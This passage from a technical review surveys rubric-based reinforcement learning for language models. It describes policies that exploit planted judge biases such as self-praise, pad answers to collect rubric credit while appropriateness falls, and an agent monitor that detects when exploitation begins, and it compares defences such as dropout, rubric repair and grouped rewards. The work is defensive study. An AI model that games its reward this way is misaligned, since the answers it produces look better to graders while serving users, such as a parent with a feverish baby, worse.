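On both tasks, the policy exploited features with higher odds ratios sooner. The researchers think this happens because training reinforces whatever accompanies success, so a feature that often appears in good answers spreads before the bonus has much effect. There were only six runs, but the order was the same with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. Self-praise was the last feature the policy exploited on both tasks, but it led to the lowest scores.

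After exploitation began, most of the features spread quickly, but the format spread slowly, probably because it was hard to produce. When the researchers asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95%.

The damage may not show up on a general benchmark. The policy that learned to praise its own answers on the instruction task scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted bias. Arena-Hard's grader is also a language model, and the researchers suggest that it may share some of the preferences the policy learned to satisfy.

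The researchers also built an agent to search training logs for exploitation. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. Its best version compared early answers with late ones and located the start of exploitation to within 16 steps in five of the six runs. In the other, it was 82 steps late. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases.

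A single planted bias with a fixed bonus is simpler than the mixture of biases in a real judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies which known weaknesses a policy exploits when trained against a particular judge, so that developers can screen judges before training.

### Using a better judge

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge cut the number of wrongly awarded credits to about a seventh and prevented the late drop in HealthBench scores. The main obstacle to using a stronger judge is cost, because reinforcement learning requires a verdict on every criterion for every sampled answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Yang and colleagues use as a stronger judge, costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

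A good judge doesn't have to be very large. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90.4% of medical criteria and 90.8% of science criteria, nearly as often as the 120B version. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 61.9% and 67.5%, and it wrongly credited more than 30% of all criteria in both subjects. Testing candidates on a few hundred graded answers is therefore a better way to choose a judge than comparing their sizes. The researchers trained policies against only two of these judges, so it is unclear how accurate the 20B model would remain during training.

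Developers can also give the judge less to decide. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), when a criterion has a definite target, the judge only extracts the relevant value from the answer. A fixed program then compares that value with the target, which the judge cannot see. For a criterion about a drug dose, the judge could no longer give credit just because the answer discussed dosing. The judge could still extract the wrong number, and the method doesn't work for criteria without a definite target, such as whether an explanation is clear.

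### Rubric Dropout

Another approach keeps the cheap judge but changes which criteria count. Rubric Dropout removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all the answers in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria so that their rewards are comparable.

Randomly removing criteria is meant to make it harder to rely on one easily exploited criterion. Suppose two answers each beat the group's average by 10 points. The first answer's lead comes from one 10-point criterion, and the second's comes from ten criteria worth one point each. If every criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both answers lead by 5 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 0 or 10, while the second's is usually between 3 and 7. The reward for the first is noisier, which should slow the policy's progress towards answers like it.

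Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. Dropout also gives no particular protection against a vague answer that the judge wrongly credits on ten criteria, because its scores look just like those of the second answer.

To test the method, they trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers to new prompts. The medical test was HealthBench Hard, and the science test was ResearchQA, a set of research questions with rubrics. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, in per cent, averaged over steps 400 to 600. The last row is the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected, averaged over the same steps.

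| | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 50% dropout | Science, no dropout | Science, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Average score, steps 400 to 600 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Wrongly credited criteria | 40.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 29.5 |

Dropout changed the peak score only slightly, but it raised the late average by about 2 points in medicine and 7 in science, mainly because scores fell less after their peak. Most of the problem remained. GPT-4o-mini still wrongly credited 29.5% of criteria in science, and the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Without dropout, stopping the science run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, about 10 points above the late average with dropout. Finding that peak requires a signal from outside the training reward, which might come from occasional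 grading by a stronger judge or from the self-internalization gap.

In medicine, dropout of 20% to 50% of the criteria raised the average late in training compared with the run without dropout, while dropout of 60% lowered it by 0.5 points. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most lowered it by 1.2 points.

Random removal is less effective against near-duplicate criteria, because a remaining copy can still reward the same behaviour. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues' Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes the whole group at once, which raises that figure to 50%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Block Dropout raised the late average by 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science compared with ordinary dropout.

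Differences this small may be due to chance, since the researchers ran nearly every setting only once. They repeated runs only for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, which they trained twice with each kind of dropout. Its late averages were 26.2 and 23.1 with ordinary dropout and 25.1 and 25.9 with Block Dropout. The two ordinary dropout runs had identical settings but differed by 3.1 points, more than the whole benefit of dropout for the larger medical model. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing.

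### Repairing the criteria before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find weak criteria before a policy can exploit them. Their method, RubricArmor, begins with a rubric that a language model wrote from the prompt alone. In each round, an attacker model writes an answer meant to meet every criterion but fail the task. A repair model revises the rubric if the judge gives the answer full marks and another model, without seeing the rubric, confirms that the answer has a serious defect. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer approves the change.

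In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer named Paris. An answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks until the repair process added a check on the other facts. The repair process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds in a row without an accepted change.

The researchers tested the rubrics by using them to choose the better of two answers on nine evaluation sets. Average accuracy was 70.11% with the original rubrics, 73.97% with the best competing method and 77.09% with RubricArmor. On one benchmark, the number of criteria per rubric rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the gain came mainly from better criteria. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers, accuracy was 71.69%.

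Three policies were trained on 2,000 prompts with each type of rubric. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.9% before training to 30.2% with the original rubrics and 33.6% with the repaired ones.

The researchers describe this as indirect evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking. They didn't measure how often the training judge gave undeserved credit as training went on. The judge for these benchmarks, GPT-4.1, is also closely related to the training judge, GPT-4.1-mini.

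RubricArmor repairs criteria, so it can't stop a judge from crediting content that isn't there, but it may make the judge's task easier because the repaired criteria include the facts needed to check an answer. On two of the three benchmark suites, the improvement was largest when the weakest judge tested, GPT-4o-mini, applied the rubrics. The attack counts only if it earns full marks, whereas a policy in training benefits from any undeserved credit, even on a single criterion.

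## How trained models exploit the sum

A policy can raise an additive reward while its answers get worse, even if the judge scores every criterion correctly. It can meet many easy criteria instead of an important one, or add material that earns points but makes the answer worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a case of this in their medical run with the stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared the trained policy's answers to 500 prompts with the untrained model's, and a panel of three frontier models judged each pair with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of those the trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it.

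The judges who didn't see the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and gave a separate overall rating.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

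Only completeness improved. Training with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, did more damage, so accurate verdicts help. In science, the overall rating fell by 1.65 with the weaker judge and by 0.31 with the stronger one. Even in that best case, the trained policy had a win rate of only 37.6% against the model it started from.

### What the rubrics give points for

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for an explanation in the rubrics. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Presence criteria, which require an answer to contain something, made up 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which require it to be free of errors or unwanted content, made up 8.6%. Criteria for specific factual statements alone accounted for 49.4%.

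A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include, but hardly every way it might mislead or ramble. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The researchers also followed individual prompts through training. When the answer to a prompt met more presence criteria, it tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the proportion of claims that were false barely changed (−0.01). These figures suggest that the policy made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims, not because each claim became less reliable.

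The effect was weaker on HealthBench, where absence criteria make up 22.5% of the weight. The overall rating fell by 0.24, and the two methods of judging disagreed in the same direction as before on 33% of prompts with clear winners. The researchers connect the weaker effect to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. However, they tested the same policy, which had trained on the unbalanced rubrics, and the overall rating didn't use a rubric, so its smaller fall must come from the different prompts.

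*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the pattern with another training judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. After training on medical rubrics, the policy beat the untrained model only 3.1% of the time when GPT-5.4 compared their answers without a rubric. One answer about coughs and allergies repeatedly reached a friendly sign-off, then gave the same advice again under a new heading. In a calculus problem, the policy found the right answer, 2π, then added a "verification" step that wrongly described the force field as conservative, which would make the answer zero.

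### Higher coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures the two sides of this change separately. Rubric coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for the particular conversation, the kind of checklist that rubric training optimises. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used. They cover whether the answer gets the main decision right for this user, for example by stating clearly that someone needs emergency care. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both.

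The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts with a weighted sum as the reward. Averaged over three runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, which alone would have looked like an improvement, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8-billion-parameter model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

One test prompt reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One requires the answer to recommend care with enough urgency, without being alarmist or burying the referral in text. The other requires it to either ask for the information needed to tell whether this is an emergency or explain what to do in each likely situation. In another case, the policy wrote 2,165 characters before telling the user to call 911.

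The researchers repeated the training and tested the policy every 50 steps. Appropriateness had fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first test and to 23.8 after 300 steps. Stopping at an earlier checkpoint would therefore have limited the damage but not avoided it.

### Why easy criteria can replace hard ones

Suppose a policy meets criterion i with probability pᵢ. If no penalties push the total below zero, the expected reward under a weighted sum is

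E[R] = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Raising pᵢ by 0.1 therefore adds 0.1 times that criterion's share of the total weight to the reward, however hard that criterion is to meet and whatever else the answer gets right.

A 100-point rubric might give 5 points for deciding correctly whether a patient needs emergency care and 5 for a reminder to drink fluids. A policy that makes the right decision 30% of the time and includes the reminder 20% of the time could gain 3.5 points on average by always deciding correctly, or 4 by always including the reminder. The reminder is also probably easier to learn, since it takes one sentence and the decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model may lack.

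GRPO adds to the difference, because a criterion affects training only if some answers in the group meet it and others don't. If each answer meets the criterion with probability p, a group of eight contains both kinds with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. That is 99% for a criterion the policy meets half the time, but only 15% for one it meets 2% of the time.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that giving each criterion a fixed weight affects what the reward favours, but it does not prove what training will do. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from training. It replaces the sum with a reward that estimates each criterion's difficulty and infers an answer's quality from its whole pattern of verdicts.

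The researchers sorted medical and science criteria into eight bands by how often Qwen3.5-4B met them before training. Training on the new reward instead of the sum raised the share of criteria met by 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven bands, including every band of medium difficulty or harder. Median answers were also shorter. The fixed-weight argument would predict these results, but each setting had only one training run, and two other base models met about as many criteria overall with either reward. Meeting more criteria also doesn't establish that people would find the answers better.

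### Testing the incentive by editing answers

A developer can check for this problem before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* takes the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical prompts, edits them to mimic what trained policies do, and records how the reward changes.

The table compares three ways of combining the same criteria. The first is the weighted sum. The second puts the criteria into a few groups, without rewording them, and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the third, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole checklist and returns one overall score. Rewards run from 0 to 100.

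| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Groups | Holistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 |
| Recommend a risky test the patient doesn't need | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

A paraphrase changes the reward by about one point, so differences of that size mean little. Under the sum, naming an item raises the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowers it by less than one. If the two effects add up, replacing an answer's key recommendation with one empty mention would raise the reward by about six points.

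Deleting the key advice barely lowers the score under the other two rules either. With grouping, this is probably because a weak answer already fails most of the groups and has little credit left to lose. Grouping therefore removes the reward for mentioning things, but it doesn't heavily penalize this omission at the start of training.

Some of the 7.3 points may also be undeserved. If the criterion is "mentions whiplash", a bare mention meets it and the judge is right to give credit. If the criterion requires an explanation, crediting a bare mention is one of the judge errors described in the previous section. The edit test measures the incentive but doesn't distinguish between these cases.

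### Changing only how the criteria are combined

The same researchers then trained policies with each rule, keeping the wording of the criteria fixed. They also trained policies on the sum while changing other things, to see whether something besides the rule could explain the fall in appropriateness. Every result for a trained policy is an average over three runs.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
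|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Groups, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Holistic score, same wording | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, KL penalty of 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 12,700 |
| Sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

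Replacing the sum with groups raised appropriateness by 8.9 points, and replacing it with a holistic score raised it by 10.7. Coverage rose too. All three runs with groups scored higher (31.9 to 38.8) than the best run with the sum (28.4). The 8-billion-parameter model gained more, reaching 47.6 with the holistic score, compared with 29.5 with the sum.

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed appropriateness. The researchers conclude that length is not the cause, but their test does not fully support this because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The policies trained with groups are better evidence, since they wrote much longer answers than the shortened ones and still scored 7.8 points higher.

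The reweighting test also doesn't rule out that a more extreme weighting would have worked better. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed formatting and duplicate criteria from the total, and gave a negative weight to criteria that asked for needless tests. Critical criteria made up 13.5% of the list. If all criteria had started with equal weights, tripling would have given the critical ones about 38% of the positive weight, so a policy could still have earned most of the reward without them.

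A KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the untrained model, did not produce a useful compromise. Small penalties removed much of the gain in coverage without restoring appropriateness. The largest penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness but kept only 1.8 of the 5.5 points of coverage gained. The researchers interpret this to mean that the penalty prevented the harm by keeping the policy from learning.

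They also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers instead of earning reward. The examples came from RubricHub, which had generated six answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest rubric score. The resulting model scored 66.3 for appropriateness, well above the untrained model, and 35.1 on HealthBench's ordinary criteria. Learning from rubric-selected answers was therefore not harmful in itself. This may be partly because choosing the best of six answers optimises the rubric score much less strongly than reinforcement learning does. Fine-tuning did lower other scores, including a fall of 12 points on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond for the larger model.

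### Missing penalties or the sum?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to rubrics with too few penalties for what a response should avoid. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up the scores. The second explanation has been tested more directly, because Mahmoud and colleagues report correlations and didn't retrain with different rubrics. But one experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supports the first explanation almost as strongly.

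The researchers added a single criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to respond to what the user asked, stay within scope and suit the person asking. The table shows appropriateness with and without this criterion.

| Rule | Original checklist | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Holistic score | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Adding the criterion improved results by 8.2 points under the sum and 7.4 under the holistic score. Switching from the sum to the holistic score improved them by 10.7 points without the criterion and 9.9 with it. The two changes helped by similar amounts and barely interacted, so both explanations are needed.

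The added criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so it is an easy way to improve that score. It had a large weight, between a sixth and a third of the total. The training judge seems to have judged it mainly by length. The judge marked the criterion unmet on 54.0% of the untrained model's answers. Adding rubric terms to those answers raised that share to 81.7%, but deleting their key sentence raised it only to 57.1%.

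Ryu and colleagues tried weaker versions of the same remedy, which helped much less. Their results for medicine include precision (the percentage of sentences in an answer that are both necessary and factually correct) and the win rate against the untrained model.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
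| Weighted sum | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 |
| Sum with two general criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 |
| Sum with heavier absence criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5 | 9,106 |
| Preference over the untrained answer | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 3,584 |
| Harmonic mean of coverage and precision | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 |

The two general criteria required every part of an answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. Adding them to the sum hardly helped. This may be partly because RubricHub's medical rubrics have around thirty criteria, so two more with ordinary weights would control only a small part of the reward. They are also all-or-nothing, so removing nine of ten needless sentences from an answer earns no credit.

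The preference reward in the fifth row compares each new answer with the untrained model's, which is close to the test, so its high win rate is unsurprising. The last row is more informative because Ryu and colleagues also trained a policy on the plain average of coverage and precision, which is still a sum. That policy reached a precision of 55.3, more than twice that of the ordinary rubric reward, although its coverage was only 26.2. A sum can therefore prevent padding if it includes a good measure of padding with enough weight. The harmonic mean, which is low whenever either part is low, kept more coverage.

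The holistic score also can't isolate the effect of adding criteria, because a judge who scores the whole answer can penalize faults that the checklist omits. In the edit test, the score fell by 4.5 points when answers recommended a needless test, even though the rubrics had no criterion against it. Some of the holistic rule's benefit may come from these penalties rather than from how it combines the criteria. The groups are the better comparison, and they recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness.

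Most of the loss remains unexplained. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests that grouped rewards recover only part of it because they still add up the groups, but the holistic score involves no sum and did about as well. Even with the extra criterion, the holistic score left the policy 10 points below the untrained model. The checklist itself may account for part of the remaining loss. An answer that meets thirty criteria will be long however the scores are combined, and a parent with a feverish baby may be better served by an answer that meets only a few.

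### Science, dialogue and writing

The same training had different effects in other subjects. To compare subjects, the researchers scored responses to 200 prompts in each on four general criteria: answering the main request first, adapting to the user's situation, leaving out unhelpful or repeated material, and distinguishing supported claims from uncertain ones. Appropriateness here is the average of the four scores.

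The table gives the change in appropriateness after training on a sum, then the change in reward from two edits to the untrained model's answers. The last two columns show how often each judge, without seeing a rubric, preferred the untrained model in pairs with a clear winner.

| Subject | Appropriateness | Name an item | Add unrequested material | Untrained preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained preferred, GPT-5.6-luna |
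|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | +7.3 | +22.7 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | −0.8 | +10.8 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | +2.4 | +17.9 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +1.3 | +18.9 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Medicine had the largest reward for naming items and the largest fall in appropriateness. Science criteria often require a derivation, which a bare mention can't supply, and 195 of 300 science edits that added only a mention left the reward unchanged. Appropriateness still fell in science, which the researchers attribute to the reward for relevant material that nobody requested.

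That account doesn't explain the result for writing, where the reward for extra material was slightly larger than in dialogue, yet appropriateness rose by 16 points. The researchers leave the reason open. The edit test can therefore show what a reward favours, but it can't by itself predict whether training will make answers better or worse.

Changing the rule also mattered less in some subjects. In dialogue, a holistic score beat the sum by 5.1 to 5.9 points across three runs, which made up most of the average loss. In science, its lead was only 0.5 to 3.2 points, and grouping the original criteria gained 2.6. The science rubrics also differ in form, averaging 7.5 criteria per question and including negative weights, while the others have 27 to 32 criteria, all positive. Four subjects are too few to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the rubric's form. Still, the science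 result suggests that some penalties aren't enough if none of them covers needless material.

### How much depends on the judges

In science, the two judges disagree almost completely about which answers are better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained policy in 262 of 300 comparisons, even though its appropriateness ratings had fallen. The trained policy's answers that it preferred met the criterion against needless material at most 1% of the time, compared with 35% to 42% for the untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the added length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. A researcher reading up on a topic might also prefer the longer answers, but someone with a quick question might not.

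The judges' ratings are more consistent for medicine, where they all fell, but by different amounts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratings on the physicians' criteria fell by 28.1 points, and GPT-5.6-luna's fell by 19.3, from 33.7 to 14.4. Ratings from Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same model family as the training judge, fell by only 8.2 points, from 78.0 to 69.8. A developer who evaluates a policy with a judge from that family may therefore miss most of the damage.

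*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also checks DeepSeek-V4-Pro against physicians' verdicts on other HealthBench answers. On a 0-to-1 measure of agreement, the model scored 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65. It matched physicians on emergency referrals but did worse than they did on complex responses (0.45 versus 0.57). This supports using it as a judge, but physicians did not directly compare the trained and untrained policies' answers.

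Win rates also depend on the instructions given to the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues told their judges to mark down padding and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions for their main results, then repeated some comparisons with instructions from another study. One policy's win rate against the untrained model rose from 20.7% to 88.6%, and another's rose from 14.3% to 65.2%. Ryu and colleagues did not retest the policy trained on the plain sum, so it is unclear how much its 97% loss rate depends on the instructions.

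## Combining scores by rules other than a plain sum

Each alternative to a plain sum makes the value of one component depend on others in a particular way, but the resulting reward is usually harder to read or gives the policy less to learn from.

To see how the rules differ, suppose a user writes that their father has had chest pain for twenty minutes and asks what it could be. Answer A covers everything in the rubric except the instruction to call an ambulance. Answer B only gives that instruction and explains how to help the father in the meantime.

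| Criterion | Points | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | 35 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to help him while waiting | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists other possible causes | 15 | Yes | No |
| Describes the tests a doctor may order | 15 | Yes | No |
| Gives advice on preventing heart disease | 15 | Yes | No |

The sum gives A 65 points and B 55, so training would favour the answer that leaves out the ambulance.

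### Groups that must hold together

After its controlled comparison of aggregation rules, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a method called ProRubric. It divides a checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task. For an urgent medical question, these are ruling out dangerous causes, investigating further and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group:

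gₖ = product of the q's in group k

R = (W₁g₁ + W₂g₂ + … + W_K g_K) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K)

Each q is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each W is the total size of the weights in a group. In the example, the first two criteria could form a group worth 55 points and the other three a group worth 45. B completes the first group and A completes only the second, so B wins by 55 to 45.

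Grouping changes what the policy gains from improving on a single criterion. If the policy meets each criterion independently of the others, the expected reward rises with pᵢ, the probability of meeting criterion i, at the rate

(group's share of the total weight) × (probability of meeting all the other criteria in the group)

Suppose the policy tells users to call an ambulance 30% of the time and explains how to help 80% of the time. Raising the first probability by 10 percentage points adds 4.4 points, compared with 3.5 under the sum. Raising the second by the same amount adds 1.65 points, compared with 2. But if the policy meets each background criterion 90% of the time, raising one to 100% adds 3.6 points, compared with 1.5 under the sum. Grouping therefore makes isolated easy points less valuable, but it can strengthen the incentive to complete an easy group.

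Groups also can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. ProRubric therefore ends each group's description with a failure clause, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains. If the background group had a clause against discussing causes in place of urgent advice, A would get nothing. In the test that edited answers before training, recommending a needless risky test lowered the reward by 5.8 points with ProRubric and by 1.4 with groups alone.

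A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writes the groups once for each prompt, before training. It rewrites the criteria in each group as a short paragraph, and the judge returns one verdict per paragraph. The judge combines the criteria as it reads, so no program multiplies scores. An auditor has two to five verdicts to examine instead of twenty or thirty, but can't tell which criterion caused a group to fail.

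The table compares policies trained with the sum and with ProRubric. The seven benchmarks cover medicine, science, writing and dialogue.

| | Untrained | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness, 4 billion parameters | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| Appropriateness, 8 billion parameters | 62.5 | 29.5 | 45.8 |
| Seven-benchmark average, 4 billion | 39.2 | 45.6 | 46.9 |
| Seven-benchmark average, 8 billion | 44.0 | 50.4 | 52.2 |

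The gain on the benchmarks is small, at 1.3 points for the smaller model (95% interval 0.2 to 2.4). ProRubric did slightly worse than the sum on ResearchQA at both sizes, and the researchers point out that broad coverage is the goal there. The gain in appropriateness is much larger, but both policies remain well below the untrained model.

One reason is that ProRubric still adds up the groups' scores, so a policy can gain points by writing more material for another group. After training, the smaller model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000. Judges who didn't see a rubric disagreed about whether training had helped. In medical comparisons with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model 33% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it 80%.

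A KL penalty worked better with ProRubric than with the sum. At a penalty of 0.01, the smaller ProRubric policy scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, while the policy trained on the sum scored 27.9 and 27.7. The untrained model's coverage was 26.6, so the ProRubric policy kept part of the gain in coverage but lost about six points of appropriateness.

Putting every criterion into one group removes compensation completely but leaves the policy with little to learn from. When the researchers tried it, the eight answers sampled for a prompt all got the same reward about two thirds of the time, and GRPO provides no training signal when the rewards are identical. Appropriateness was about the same as with several groups, at 36.9, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5. Giving each group a mark from 0 to 3 instead of a pass or fail made almost no difference to either score. The researchers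 therefore claim only that it helps to stop scoring each criterion separately and adding up the scores, not that strict pass-or-fail groups are best.

### Criteria that depend on other criteria

In the example, advice on helping the father while he waits is worth much less if nobody has called an ambulance. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is named for the mistake of counting a criterion when the condition that makes it relevant is missing. This can happen even when the judge is right about every criterion. It also affects penalties. For example, an answer should lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer mainly when it gives clinical advice.

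Their method, GEAR, draws a graph with an arrow from each condition (the parent) to the criteria that depend on it (the children). It then reduces each child's score according to how likely its parents are to hold:

q̂ᵢ = pᵢ × product over all parents j of [q̂ⱼ + (1 − q̂ⱼ)λ]

Here pᵢ is the judge's score for the criterion, q̂ᵢ is the adjusted score, and λ is the share of its score the child keeps if the parent fails. The researchers set λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that determines whether the child applies. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

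If calling an ambulance is a strong prerequisite for helping while waiting, A keeps only 4 of those 20 points, and its total falls to 49, below B's 55. If the judge had been unsure and given A a score of 0.3 for the ambulance, A would have kept 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44% of the 20 points. The credit falls gradually with the score, so a small change in the judge's confidence can't remove all of it.

Lv and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO, changing only the aggregation rule. They also tested hard gating, which uses the same graph but gives a child no credit when a parent fails. The table gives average scores over three runs on three benchmarks, for health, writing and law.

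| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The gain over the plain sum depends on how the arrows are arranged. With Qwen2.5-7B, the health score was 62.9 with the real graph, 56.7 with the sum, and 55.8 with the arrows rearranged at random. People who compared 250 pairs of answers without knowing their source preferred GEAR's in 73% of cases that weren't ties. However, they judged how well the answers followed the rubric, not whether an expert would consider them correct. The benchmark scores also come from rubrics, and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, rubric scores rose while appropriateness fell.

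A simpler method is to write each prerequisite into the wording of the criterion that depends on it, then add the scores as usual. This achieved more than half of GEAR's gain. Averaged over both policies, it scored 70.2, compared with 66.5 for the original sum and 73.3 for GEAR. A criterion such as "tells the user to call an ambulance and explains how to help while waiting" already contains the interaction, so the scores can simply be added, but the judge's verdict no longer shows which half failed.

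GEAR may also remove credit that an answer deserves. When the judge gave both a parent and its child at least 0.5, the child kept on average only 27% of its score under GEAR, compared with 19% under hard gating. In 300 cases that people had labelled, GEAR kept 65% of the legitimate credit, compared with 23% for hard gating.

To audit the reward, a person has to read the graph as well as the weights. HealthBench rubrics average about eleven criteria and eleven arrows. An 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, draws the arrows from the prompt and the rubric alone. Two people checked 180 of the arrows and found 92% valid, but this check couldn't show how many arrows the model had missed.

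Lv and colleagues note that an unmet condition can only reduce a criterion's effect, and that GEAR doesn't cover alternatives or criteria that exclude each other. A rubric writer could still reward confidence in right answers and penalise it in wrong ones by listing confidence twice, once with a positive weight that applies only if the answer is right and once with a negative weight that applies only if it is wrong.

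### Vetoes and caps

Some failures should cancel everything else. In the instructions that Gunjal and colleagues gave to the model that wrote their rubrics, an essential criterion is one whose "omission invalidates the response". Their weighted sum doesn't enforce this. A veto does, by multiplying the whole reward by the verdict on each critical criterion:

R = (weighted sum) × v₁ × v₂ × … × vₘ

If the ambulance criterion is a veto, A gets 0 and B keeps its 55 points. *CARE* (2026) uses this formula with criteria written to catch reward hacking. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, uses a similar rule in which a confirmed pitfall cancels both the rubric's partial credit and the credit for a correct final answer.

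A policy learns little from a veto it rarely passes. If 5% of its answers pass, all eight answers in a GRPO group fail 66% of the time and get the same reward of zero, whereas they would still have received different scores under the sum.

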